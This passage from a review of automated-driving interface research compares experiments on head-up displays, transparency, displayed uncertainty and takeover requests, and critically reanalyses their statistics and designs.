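| Trust (1 to 7), clear air | 4.62 | 5.53 | 0.66 |
| Trust (1 to 7), fog | 4.12 | 5.38 | 0.95 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The effect size g divides the difference between two averages by a measure of spread, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The published values seem to use the spread of each person's change between drives. The more common choice is the spread of scores between people, which would make the effects on the test scores about 1.2 in clear air and 1.7 in fog. People in fog with the display did better than people in clear air without it.

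The researchers also expected the display to reduce the harm that fog does to awareness. In fog, test scores fell by 5 percentage points with the display and 10 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.416). Self-rated awareness, however, fell significantly less with the display.

People's ratings of their own awareness were moderately related to their scores across all drives, but only weakly when the display was on. In clear weather with the display, people who felt they perceived more even tended to score slightly lower. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the display may lead people to overestimate their awareness. They consider even a purely subjective gain useful in a highly reliable car. At SAE Level 2, however, a driver who wrongly believes she has seen everything has less reason to check.

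The scoring may also have favoured the display. Participants gained points for marking real threats and lost none for marking harmless objects, so a display that outlines many objects could raise the score without helping people tell the two apart. This matters because about half of the questions concerned perception.

Half of the participants agreed that the display distracted them or kept them from observing the street for themselves, and 22% said that it blocked their view. Yet 81% would have preferred it to a conventional display in a real car. The graphics were also easier to view in the simulator than they would be on a real windscreen. The outlines and arrows appeared at the same depth as the objects they marked, so participants did not have to refocus between the two, and there was no changing daylight to make the graphics harder to see.

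### Lower awareness with a display

In *Little Road Driving HUD*, Currano and colleagues (2021) found that situation awareness was lower with a head-up display than without one, which they had not expected. They showed 298 people online videos of two driving scenes with either no head-up display, a minimal one or a complex one. The minimal display marked pedestrians and other critical objects and signs. The complex one also showed navigation, the state of the vehicle and other relevant information. Awareness also fell as the driving scene became more complex, and the scene may have reduced it more than the display did.

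The researchers tried measuring complexity in several ways, including the number of items, the number of categories of item and the number of lit pixels. These measures can differ a great deal. Boxes around ten pedestrians are ten items in one category and light few pixels, whereas a broad green band along the car's path is one item but lights many. The first two measures depend mostly on what information is shown, and the third depends on how it is drawn. An experimenter could hold the items constant and vary only the pixels, for example by replacing filled shapes with outlines.

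The effects of each combination of scene and display also depended on driving style, so an average over all drivers can hide a benefit for some and harm for others. The overall drop in awareness therefore does not show that every driver is better off without a windshield display.

Practice is one possible reason awareness rose so much in Munich and fell here, since someone who has to work out what a symbol means has less attention left for the road. Lindemann and colleagues explained every element beforehand and gave each participant a test drive of about five minutes, which ended only once the person had seen all the elements in use. Currano and colleagues' participants saw their display in only two scenes.

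The result of an awareness test also depends on which objects the questions cover. Suppose people without a display answer half of all questions correctly. A display raises their score to 80% on objects that it marks but lowers it to 40% on everything else, because they attend to the marks. If seven of ten questions concern marked objects, the average rises to 68% and the display seems to help. If only two do, the average falls to 48% and the same display seems to do harm. Researchers should therefore report scores for marked and unmarked objects separately, since a driver also needs to notice hazards that the car has missed.

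### Understanding the car but not the road

*Designing HMIs for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Aghaei, 2022), a student project at Chalmers University of Technology, suggests that drivers can become more aware of the car without becoming more aware of the road. It compared two displays for an SAE Level 2 car. Twenty students watched two videos of about 45 seconds, one of a junction and one of a lane change, with a different display each time. The simpler display showed the car's surroundings and an icon that told the driver to take over. The fuller one had a combined map and sensor view, status icons, a panel of instructions, a progress bar and spoken messages. Both appeared on a tablet to the right of the video, not on the windscreen.

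With the simpler display, 13 of the 20 students missed the takeover request, partly because they did not understand the icon, which a few mistook for a seat-belt symbol. Only one missed the request with the fuller display, and 11 responded early because that display had announced it. However, the fuller display did not improve their knowledge of the traffic. Their answers did not differ reliably between the displays on 12 of the 13 questions, and on the other, about the number of vehicles crossing the junction, they did worse with the fuller display (p = 0.042). With 13 questions, at least one such difference would occur by chance about half the time.

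Aghaei attributes the lack of improvement to distraction. Students rated the fuller display as significantly more distracting, and eight said it contained too much information. Half of the students complained about the tablet's position, but that was the same for both displays, so it cannot explain why the fuller one was worse. Nobody tracked the students' eyes, so the distraction explanation is plausible but unproven. There was also no condition without a display, so the result does not show whether either display made drivers less aware than they would have been without one.

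One problem clearly came from how the fuller display was drawn. It combined roads and buildings from a stored map with vehicles that the sensors had detected, and some students could not tell which was which. A driver might assume that the car has detected everything in the picture and will avoid it. In a later version, Aghaei drew the sensor data in blue and faded the map. This version shows more about what the car perceives without adding any objects, but it has not been tested separately.

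### Looking for a friend

*Find My Friend* (Zhang, You et al., 2024) reports experiments in which more transparency led to better results. A person gives an automated car a photograph of a friend, and both look for the friend along the road. If the person spots the friend first, she either takes control or tells the car to drive there. If the car spots the friend first, it either asks for her approval or drives there without asking. The researchers combined these four kinds of interaction with three levels of transparency based on the SAT model.

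People reported more satisfaction, trust and mutual dependence with more transparent displays. Their workload was lower when the car acted more independently. The researchers recommend combining the greatest independence with the most transparency, which did best.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the experiments on windscreen clutter. When a car brakes for a visible cyclist, the driver can usually see both the cyclist and the reason for braking. But she can't see whether the car has recognised her friend among the people on the pavement, or where it plans to stop. She can get this information only from the car, and it matters to a goal she has just set. She also has little need to search the rest of the road for hazards while she reads.

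The studies also measured different outcomes. Satisfaction and trust can rise even if a person notices less of the traffic, so these results do not contradict Currano and colleagues' finding. They also do not establish that trust was better calibrated. To test calibration, researchers could have the car sometimes pick out a stranger and see whether people with the fullest display objected sooner.

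*Information vs situation* (2025), an online study from Uppsala University, also suggests that information helps most when the scene does not explain the car's behaviour. Its 206 participants looked at still images and imagined being in an automated car. Half saw a simple interface showing navigation and speed, and half saw a full list of the data the car was processing and its recommended action. In one scenario, another car cut in on a motorway. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street, and a school came into view only afterwards.

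The fuller interface produced small gains in trust and comfort in some scenes. The clearest gain was in comfort when the car slowed for no visible reason. The published effect size implies that a person with the fuller interface would report more comfort than one with the simple interface about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. This was also the only scene in which more information led people to leave more of the driving to the car. However, the scenes were still images, so nothing changed while people read the list, and the list covered none of the road.

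### Showing less when less will do

Different scenes call for different information, so a display could add detail when the car does something puzzling and remove it when the reason is obvious. Lindemann and colleagues' display already partly worked this way, but they did not compare it with one that showed everything all the time. In interviews about five driving situations, Aghaei found that drivers needed mostly different information in each. The final design from that project includes untested reminders, such as one to look both ways before a junction, that disappear once a camera detects that the driver has looked.

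In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Ding, Jia and Du (2024) designed and evaluated displays for highly automated cars, with the displays adapting to how critical the situation is. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports two experiments on takeover requests in urban and rural settings, in which people did other tasks while the car drove. The experiments compared time limits and display positions. Based on the results, the paper proposes an adaptive system and recommends, for example, head-up displays and more time for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings.

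In a simulator experiment on SAE Level 4 driving, fifty first-time users took the same trip three times, once with no information about the automation, once with a permanent display, and once with an adaptive display that showed information only when the situation required it. Both displays improved trust and the feeling of safety. People who trusted automated cars from the start felt safest with the adaptive display, while more sceptical people tended to feel safest with the permanent one. Participants in a small workshop before the Uppsala study were similarly divided. Some wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency, and others wanted to be able to check its view of the scene at any moment.

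These results concern how people feel in a car that works properly. If the car can fail, an adaptive display has a weakness that a permanent one lacks. Suppose the car marks only the objects that affect its plan, and a cyclist near a parked van has no outline. The driver cannot tell whether the car classified him as irrelevant or failed to detect him, and the software that decides whether the situation is critical may also have missed him. Marking every detected road user faintly, and those that affect the plan more strongly, would remove the ambiguity but add some clutter.

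## Unreliable automation and displayed uncertainty

A display cannot warn the driver about a cyclist the software has not detected. If the software has detected something but its identity or next movement is uncertain, the display can show that uncertainty. The two problems need different experiments. For the first, researchers make a system give false information without warning and test whether people trust it less. For the second, they show people the system's confidence level and test whether people watch the system more closely when that level is low.

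### An agent that is wrong a third of the time

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) reports a study in which 30 drivers at Virginia Tech used a simulated SAE Level 3 car with a small talking robot on board. Half the drivers heard only accurate information, while the other 15 heard information that was false one time in three. On the first drive, the robot announced what was happening or what the driver should do, and then explained why. On the second, a different robot made the same kind of announcement but explained why only if the driver said "more information". The announcement and the explanation correspond roughly to SAT levels 1 and 2, although the study uses another researcher's list of what a robot should disclose.

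Drivers noticed the errors. Their average agreement with "The system was accurate" was 4.87 out of 7 with the unreliable robot and 5.73 with the reliable one. But their trust questionnaire scores did not differ significantly with the robot's reliability (p = 0.17) or with how it delivered its reasons (p = 0.71).

Taylor and colleagues also measured trust through behaviour, by counting how often drivers obeyed a takeover request. When the robot explained itself only if asked, drivers obeyed the unreliable version less often than the reliable one (p = 0.035), but when it explained itself unprompted, reliability made no difference. The researchers conclude that unprompted explanations kept drivers from noticing that they should trust the unreliable robot less.

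That conclusion rests on only nine refusals by drivers out of 240 requests. The published test statistics fit only one pattern of refusals, except that they don't determine which group had three in the first row.

| | Drivers who refused a request, reliable robot | Drivers who refused a request, unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons volunteered (first drive) | 2 or 3 of 15 | 3 or 2 of 15 |
| Reasons on request (second drive) | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

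Drivers with the unreliable robot therefore refused only one or two more requests when it explained itself only when asked. An exact test of the second row, which suits such small numbers better than the paper's approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The order of the drives is also a problem, because everyone heard the full explanations first. By the second drive, the drivers with the unreliable robot had had more time to learn that it made mistakes.

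Refusing may not have shown better calibration either. The requests came when the car had reached a limit, for instance in fog or at roadworks, so the driver was supposed to take over every time. A driver who refuses also leaves the car in control, which could mean that she distrusts the robot but trusts the car. A test of whether drivers can tell good requests from bad ones would have to include some unnecessary requests from the robot.

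Reliability had a clearer effect on takeover time. Drivers took over in 1.54 seconds with the reliable robot and 2.45 seconds with the unreliable one (p = 0.037), measured from the end of the words "please take over". At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 13 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard false information checked the road before acting. If so, the delay was a sensible response to a robot that was often wrong, but it still left drivers less time to deal with the hazard.

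After taking over from the unreliable robot, drivers reached a higher top speed if it had volunteered its reasons (90 km/h against 85). The researchers attribute this to false confidence. Average speed, minimum speed and steering did not differ, so the evidence for risky driving is weak. Overall workload did not differ either, although drivers reported slightly more effort with the robot that waited to be asked (p = 0.05). Some said that having to ask for information could be dangerous under time pressure, and nine of the 30 drivers never asked.

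### Earlier and later drivers at Virginia Tech

*The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (Zang and Jeon, 2022) reports an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with the same robots and the same fixed order of drives. Zang and Jeon recruited 27 drivers and analysed data from 25. They wrote the robots' lines with the SAT model in mind, and made the unreliable robot right 60% of the time. When they paused the simulation to test awareness, drivers scored 81% on questions about their surroundings with the reliable robot and 64% with the unreliable one. Drivers also reported less effort with the reliable robot, but their stated trust did not differ.

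The pattern of obedience differed from that in the 2023 paper. When the robot gave its reasons without being asked, drivers obeyed the unreliable robot every time and the reliable one 84% of the time, though the interaction was not significant (p = 0.08). The two experiments give no consistent evidence that explanations change how well drivers' obedience matches a robot's reliability.

The study of these 27 drivers also appears as the first experiment in a master's thesis by Zang (2023), *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance*. The 30 drivers in Taylor and colleagues' paper seem to be a different sample, since their average age was 24.6, compared with 21.5 in the earlier group. Adding three people to the original 27 would give that average only if the three averaged about 53, which the narrow spread of ages rules out. A few people may still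 have taken part in both studies.

The second experiment in the thesis had 53 new participants. Each driver heard a small, medium or large amount of information from the agent, and experienced both a reliable and an unreliable agent. *When more is less* reports the same design and findings with 48 participants, so it is almost certainly the same experiment after some exclusions and should not count as a replication.

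| | Zang and Jeon | Taylor and colleagues | Zang, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied besides reliability | Reasons volunteered or on request | Reasons volunteered or on request | Amount of information |
| Stated trust | No difference | No difference | Higher with the medium amount, but only from a reliable agent |
| Takeover time with a reliable agent | No difference | Shorter | Longer |
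| Workload | Less effort with a reliable agent | No difference by reliability | Lower with the medium amount, but only from a reliable agent |
| Awareness | Better perception with a reliable agent | Not measured | Higher with the medium amount, but only from a reliable agent |

The medium amount of information raised trust only when the agent was trustworthy. This is the best sign of calibrated trust in the three experiments, though it concerns the trust participants reported, not how much they relied on the agent.

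Doubt about the agent may explain the opposite results for takeover time. A driver who doubts the agent may respond more slowly because she checks the request first, or faster because she is already watching the road. Drivers in Zang's second experiment experienced both agents and could compare them, which may have taught them when to watch the road. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Lower trust and faster takeovers

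In these experiments the agent never indicated when it might be wrong. A car that shows its confidence gives the driver a chance to prepare. Helldin and colleagues tested such a display in 2013, using seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how well the car could drive itself. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) reports that drivers who could see the car's uncertainty trusted it less than a control group did, took over faster, and spent more time on non-driving tasks.

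The bars showed people when to pay attention, which may explain why those who trusted the car less also watched the road less. For example, suppose a car fails once in 1,000 minutes in normal conditions and once in 20 minutes when low sun dazzles its camera. In an hour's drive with ten minutes of low sun, about 91% of the expected failures fall within those ten minutes. A driver who watches the road only then, when the bars are low, would be watching during about nine in ten failures, compared with one in six if she watched for ten minutes chosen at random.

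After the drive, this driver might well rate her trust lower than someone who never learned that the sun was a problem. Her rating would better match the car's actual reliability, and she would still let the car drive without intervening for 50 of the 60 minutes. A single rating for the whole drive cannot show that her trust varied with the conditions. Researchers would need to ask about trust, or measure reliance, separately for when the bars are high and when they are low, because lower trust throughout the drive could simply mean that the display made people nervous.

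In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) found that drivers gave higher trust ratings to automation that displayed a symbol when it was unsure. Each driver experienced both reliable and unreliable automation. When it failed, drivers with the symbol were safer, keeping a longer time to collision. They also knew more about the automation's limits. Helldin and colleagues' bars, by contrast, sped up takeovers but lowered trust ratings. Perhaps some people trust a car more when it shows its limits.

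A change in drivers' behaviour to match the degree of uncertainty would be better evidence than a trust rating. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, report such a change in a simulator, using a display that resembled a changing heartbeat. With this display, drivers monitored the car more often and took over better, but the animation drew too much of their attention. Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, likewise found that uncertainty feedback gave drivers a more accurate picture of the system than conventional alarms did.

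Displaying the car's confidence can also slow the driver's decision. In *Can you rely on me*, a simulator study with 49 people, the car was unsure what a pedestrian would do, and the driver could decide whether to stop or drive on. Drivers took longer to enter their decision when the car showed its own pending decision with a confidence value. The extra time might be worthwhile if it led to better decisions, but it also leaves less distance to stop for the pedestrian.

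### A light that turns red in fog

A driver can notice the colour of an ambient light without looking straight at it, so the light partly avoids the problem of displays that draw the eyes. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, tested one with 54 people, mostly students, in a simulator at Shenzhen University. The light was green in normal conditions, yellow when the car was less certain, for example at faded lane markings, and red in the most uncertain situations, such as dense fog. In two of the eight events, the car also issued a takeover request three seconds before it would reach an obstacle. Participants worked through grids of numbers while the car drove.

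The researchers divided participants into six groups of about nine. Depending on the group, the light stayed constant, blinked or "breathed", with the brightness rising and falling faster as the colour changed towards red. Half of the groups also saw a short text when the light was red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". This text is SAT level 2 information because it gives the reason for the car's uncertainty.

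| | Blinking or breathing light, compared with a constant one | Text explanation, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | No difference | Shorter |
| Minimum time to collision | No difference | Longer |
| Lane keeping | No difference | Less steady |
| Workload | Higher | No difference |
| Acceptance and perceived usefulness | No difference | Lower |
| Trust | No difference | No difference |

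The text appeared before the takeover request, and some drivers intervened before the request came. The text may have helped as an early warning rather than as an explanation. A text that gave no reason, such as "Prepare to take over", might have worked just as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that people disliked the text because they already knew what they needed from the light. The faster takeovers count against this, since the text evidently gave drivers something that the light did not.

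The researchers apparently counted some people more than once, as in the truck experiment, which makes some of the differences less certain than the published p-values would indicate. With 54 people in six groups, such a test can have at most 48 error degrees of freedom (a measure of the number of independent observations), but the takeover tests have 78 and the questionnaire tests up to 96. If each person's scores were identical to one another, the effect of the text on takeover time would still be significant (p of about 0.03 instead of 0.007), as would the effect of the light on workload. The effects on lane keeping (p of about 0.11) and acceptance (p of about 0.08) would not be significant.

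Based on Huang and colleagues' results, a constant light with a text explanation would be a better choice for safety than the breathing light with explanations that they recommend when safety comes first. Their recommendation is based on skin conductance, a sign of arousal, which was higher with the breathing light than with the constant one. But arousal is useful only if it helps people drive, and the breathing light raised workload without improving any measure of takeover performance.

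Every group had a coloured light, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying uncertainty is better than not displaying it. It also did not test whether drivers calibrated their reliance to the car's uncertainty. The light turned red in four events, and the driver had to intervene in two of them. The researchers could have compared how much drivers watched the road under green, yellow and red light, but they analysed gaze only under red, where it did not differ between the groups.

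### A fourth kind of content

The Shenzhen paper treats uncertainty as a distinct kind of transparency. It restates the three SAT levels as intent, rationale and capability, and defines capability as how confident the system is in the current conditions. This differs somewhat from the Army's model, which Zang and Jeon follow, where confidence is only one part of SAT level 3.

There is a good case for separating uncertainty from projection. A car can be uncertain about its reasons for acting (SAT level 2), as well as about whether a shape is a cyclist or what he will do next. In the street with the parked van, it may brake because it infers that the van is about to pull out, even though it is not certain that anyone is in the driver's seat. A driver can tell at a glance whether the shape is a cyclist, and perhaps whether the van is occupied, but she has to wait to see what the cyclist will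 do.

An ambient light shows all three uncertainties as one colour, so the driver knows that she should look but not where. A drawing can attach the uncertainty to the cyclist, but only someone already looking at the display will see it. The uncertain paths that Colley and colleagues drew in their first experiment also did not change trust. The light could prompt the driver to look up, and the drawing could then show her what is uncertain. None of the ambient-light groups saw this combination.

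Displayed uncertainty also differs from the other content because it indicates how much the driver should believe the rest of the display. If the displayed confidence is wrong, a driver who follows it perfectly will trust the car too much or too little. For example, if a car shows 95% confidence on 100 stretches of road but copes with only 80 of them, she will overestimate its reliability by 15 percentage points. In the Shenzhen study, the experimenters scripted the events and chose the colours to match. Software in a real car has to estimate its own reliability, and the estimate may be too high in unfamiliar situations. If the software missed a cyclist, the light would stay green.

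### Trust without errors

*From Overtrust to Distrust* measured trust across repeated takeover requests. Its 26 participants, all students in South Korea, tapped targets on a tablet while a simulated SAE Level 3 car drove. The car issued takeover requests for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a jaywalker, always in that order. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after a practice drive and again after each request.

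By the third request, trust had risen by 1.37 points in the half of the group with lower trust after practice and by 0.69 points in the other half. Trust then levelled off, with a small, non-significant dip after the jaywalker. *From Overtrust to Distrust* interprets this as calibration, because experience brought the two halves closer together.

Regression to the mean could explain some of the convergence, since people who score low on a first questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between, because some of them scored low by chance. People can also agree about a car and still be wrong, and the study didn't measure how much trust this car deserved. Unlike the experiments in *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), it staged no malfunctions, so it shows that trust can rise after the car asks for help, but not how trust changes after an error.

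Participants who trusted the car more also tapped more targets (r = 0.43). The reported p-value, below 0.001, is possible only if the analysis treated all four ratings from each person as independent. With 26 independent observations, one per person, the p-value would be about 0.03. Both trust and tapping increased over the session, so practice could produce some of the correlation.

Takeover times did not change significantly as trust rose. Between the first request and the fourth, drivers could plausibly have become anywhere from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower. At 50 km/h, a 0.47-second delay would add 6.5 metres to the distance travelled before takeover. The hazard also changed, from a broken-down vehicle in the first request to a person on foot in the last. Drivers may react faster to a person, which could hide a delay caused by greater trust.

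## Takeovers the car asks for

Several steps must take place between a takeover request and the driver's first movement of the wheel, and information on a display can speed up one step while slowing down another.

### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the driver reads. It detects that roadworks have closed its lane and beeps. The driver looks up, sees the closed lane, decides whether to brake or change lanes, turns the wheel or presses a pedal, and steadies the car's speed and position. These steps overlap, since her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the problem.

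*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers requested by the car. Researchers usually treat a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Other studies measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. This hands-on time hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex, so it is a poor measure of what a display contributes.

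Each SAT level could help at some steps and cost time at others.

| Step | What could help | What could cost time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | SAT level 3: the car's limits and confidence, so that the driver looks up early | Having to check the display repeatedly |
| Signal | SAT level 1: the car is handing back control | An unfamiliar sound or icon |
| Glance to the road | SAT level 1: a mark on the object the car has detected | Text or a map that keeps her eyes on a screen |
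| Understanding | SAT level 2: the reason for the request | Reading a reason she can already see |
| Decision | SAT level 3: where other vehicles will go, and what the car will do if she does nothing | Comparing the car's predictions with her own |
| First control input | Very little | Any new message |
| Stabilisation | SAT level 1: which controls the car still operates | Explanations that arrive while she is steering |

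Drivers seem to spend much of their response time understanding the traffic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task responded in 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues report that drivers given a short time budget take over quickly but drive poorly because they overreact. With more time, they respond later and drive more steadily. Beyond a certain point, extra time helps little, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. *ELI*, a 2026 paper on a conversational interface for drivers, warns that a driver can respond fast without understanding the traffic or the reason for the request.

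A delay in braking matters more when the time budget is short. Suppose a car travelling at speed v would reach a stationary obstacle T seconds after the takeover request. A driver who starts braking after t seconds needs a deceleration of at least v / (2(T − t)) to stop before the obstacle. At 100 km/h with a time budget of seven seconds, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds needs a moderate 2.5 metres per second squared, and one who first checks her mirrors and brakes after three seconds needs 3.5, which is also moderate. With a budget of three seconds, the first driver needs 9.3, which is about the limit on a dry road, and the second hits the obstacle.

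Designers also cannot rely on the average takeover time, which is 2.7 seconds across the studies that Liang and colleagues cite. Some drivers take far longer, so a time budget that suits the average driver may be too short for them.

### Waiting for the beep

A driver who anticipates a traffic conflict has completed most of these steps before the car beeps. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, reports a University of Toronto simulator experiment on such anticipation. In it, 48 drivers supervised an SAE Level 2 car that could brake only gently, at up to 2.9 metres per second squared. Each driver used one of three windscreen displays, with eight novices and eight experienced drivers per display.

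The baseline display showed only whether the automation was on. The second display added takeover requests and the automation's capability. Up to four green bars lay across the road ahead, and fewer bars meant the car could handle only gentler braking by the vehicle in front. The bars turned orange when the car was handling a braking vehicle, and red, with beeps and a "brake" icon, when the driver had to intervene. The third display also had a small map showing the relevant vehicles, their possible paths and any conflict between them, in the lower right corner of the windscreen.

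He et al. do not use the SAT model, but by the Army's definitions the capability bars are level 3 because they show a limitation. The map combines detected vehicles (level 1) with projections (level 3).

Each driver met eight events. In one, a slow tractor made a line of vehicles brake in turn, and in another, a slow truck led the vehicle behind it to pull into the driver's lane. The car could handle four of the events, and the driver had to intervene in the other four. Warning signs, such as the tractor, were visible for roughly 10 to 37 seconds beforehand. The takeover request came only when the conflict had begun, for example when the vehicle directly ahead braked. Drivers could meanwhile search for phrases on a touchscreen, which the researchers encouraged by offering a small payment.

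Three raters watched videos and judged whether drivers had braked or otherwise intervened before the event began, or had at least prepared to, for example by moving a foot towards a pedal.

| | Automation status only | With requests and capability | With requests, capability and traffic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of acting or preparing early, relative to baseline | 1 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| First look at the warning signs | Earlier | Latest | Earlier |
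| Time on the phrase task once the signs were visible | Middle | Most | Least |
| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, driver had to intervene | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
| Smallest gap, car could cope | Longer | Shortest | Longer |
| Trust (1 to 7), relative to baseline | 0 | +1.59 | +0.94 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 40.3 | 31.2 | 34.5 |

If drivers with the baseline display had acted or prepared early in 30% of events, the odds in the table would mean that drivers would have done so in about 10% of events with requests and capability and 53% with the map. The differences in workload were not significant.

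When the display gave only takeover requests and capability information, nobody intervened before an event began. Some drivers had a foot or hand ready but waited for the request. He and colleagues see a risk of over-reliance in this. But they had told everyone to use the automation as much as possible and to take over only when necessary. Since the display beeped exactly when a takeover was necessary, waiting for the beep was a reasonable way to follow the instructions. Waiting would be dangerous in a car that can fail without a request.

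The map did not lead to more early interventions than the baseline display. The gain came from drivers who got ready to intervene. Drivers with the map looked at the warning signs on the road for about as long as the baseline group but spent less time on the phrase task. They may have used that time to look at the map, but the researchers analysed only glances at the signs and the task. It is therefore unclear whether the map helped drivers interpret what they saw on the road or only alerted them that something was about to happen.

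He and colleagues conclude that the map supported appropriate reliance. Their experiment can test this because half of the events exceeded the car's ability. Well-calibrated drivers would have acted or prepared more often before those events than before the ones the car could handle. The drivers in the study did not reliably do so (p = 0.37), and there was no clear evidence that the display affected this difference (p = 0.19). The two versions of each event differed mainly in distances and speeds, so drivers may not have been able to tell them apart in time. The map made drivers readier in general, which is useful because holding a foot over the brake has almost no downside, but it did not help them identify the events that required them to act.

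When drivers had to intervene, the gap was clearly longer with the map than with the baseline display (p < 0.001). The evidence was weaker for adding takeover requests and capability to the baseline (p = 0.046) and for then adding the map (p = 0.03). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Experienced drivers seem to have benefited most, since He and colleagues report no significant difference in gaps between the displays among novices. No group had the map without takeover requests, so the experiment can't show whether the map would have worked as well alone.

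### Reasons for the request

None of the Toronto displays gave a reason in words. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator experiment on SAE Level 3 driving in which 64 people used a basic or an explanatory display. The text accompanies a dataset, apparently published before any full paper, and does not specify what the explanations contained or how long drivers had to respond.

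The explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover time, whether the takeover was planned (p = 0.295) or unplanned (p = 0.340). But drivers with this display controlled the car more steadily, with 46% less deviation in sideways speed and 58% less in steering angle (both p < 0.001). They also rated their trust and perceived safety higher before, during and after the takeover, by more than 1.4 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen person with the explanatory display would give a higher rating than one with the basic display about 84% of the time.

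Takeover time may still have differed between the displays, despite the p-value of 0.295. If 32 people used each display, that result is compatible with a true difference of up to about three quarters of a standard deviation. The standard deviation is around one second in many of the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, so a difference of more than half a second could have gone undetected.

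The steering result is also ambiguous, because the display's explanations may have changed which manoeuvre people chose, and a driver who brakes in her lane steers less than one who changes lanes. The description reports only that trust was higher, though it suggests that the display might have calibrated trust.

Explanations had almost the opposite effect in Huang and colleagues' experiment with ambient lights, where drivers took over faster but kept their lane less steadily. The timing may account for this, since the text appeared before the takeover request and drivers could understand the problem before their response was timed. Steering steadily after the request would have been difficult, since in one event a stopped vehicle was only 33 metres ahead. An explanation that arrives with the request is less likely to shorten the response, although it may still help the driver choose what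 to do.

A third experiment tested takeover requests that included the reason in the request itself. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, gave 31 drivers a different message on each of four drives, seven seconds before the car would reach an accident. Two of the messages began with "An accident ahead", and drivers took over about 0.9 seconds sooner with these than with the other two (p = 0.02). But according to the paper, the experimenter pressed the brake to imitate automatic slowing only when the message didn't mention the accident. Drivers had less reason to hurry with those messages because the car was already slowing.

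The messages that gave no reason were also odd requests, such as "Slowing down = fewer collisions", which mentions no hazard. A plain "Please take over" would have been a fairer comparison. Half of the messages warned of more collisions instead of promising fewer. These warnings irritated drivers more and did not make them respond faster.

### Trust after a request or a malfunction

In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, trust rose over three takeover requests, but participants rated it only after each one, so the study could have missed a brief fall and recovery. Kraus and colleagues had participants rate their trust more often in the two simulator experiments of *The more you know*.

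In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a car drove itself along a motorway and overtook seven times. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre and each takeover request. Among the 15 people whose car had no malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over the drive. The first takeover request lowered average trust in the whole sample from 5.52 to 5.28, but trust returned to 5.52 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. It fell again after a second request late in the session and had not recovered by the final rating.

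The other 16 people also experienced a malfunction. The car gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. The first group's trust also fell slightly at the same point, from 5.33 to 5.22, without a malfunction, possibly because Kraus and colleagues had switched to a longer questionnaire for that rating. The malfunction still had an effect, since trust fell more in the group that experienced it (p ≈ 0.04, calculated from the published statistics).

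The second experiment, with 47 people and no takeover requests, tested the effect of giving people information in advance. Before driving, about half the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode. The information did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive (5.19 against 5.33).

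When the car then malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without the information, then recovered to 5.55. It hardly changed among people with the information, going from 5.75 to 5.67. Kraus and colleagues conclude that advance information prevents the fall. But the groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the conclusion is based on finding a significant dip in one group and no significant dip in the other. Comparing the dips directly, again from the published statistics, gives a p-value of about 0.14. The people who received the explanation also experienced a practice malfunction, which may have mattered more.

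If drivers learn about the car's limitations (SAT level 3), such as difficulty with reflections, before the drive, they don't need time to read about them when they approach something like a white truck.

It is less clear whether the recovered trust was well calibrated. One breakdown in a 37-kilometre drive is a good reason to trust a car less for some time. Yet by the seventh overtaking manoeuvre, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car at least as much as those who had not (5.99 against 5.72, not a significant difference). The safe stop may have reassured them that the car could deal with its own faults. The ratings cannot show how they would react to a fault the car did not detect, and the researchers did not report how well anyone took over.

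### Which takeover measures changed

| Experiment | Information added | Takeover time | Driving afterwards | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Traffic map, added to requests and capability | Not reported | Longer gaps when the driver had to intervene | No reliable change |
| *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* | Explanations | No reliable change | Steadier | Higher |
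| Huang and colleagues | Reason, shown before the request | Shorter | More time to collision, less steady lane keeping | No reliable change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reason, in the request | Shorter, but the car's braking also differed | Not reported | Not reported |

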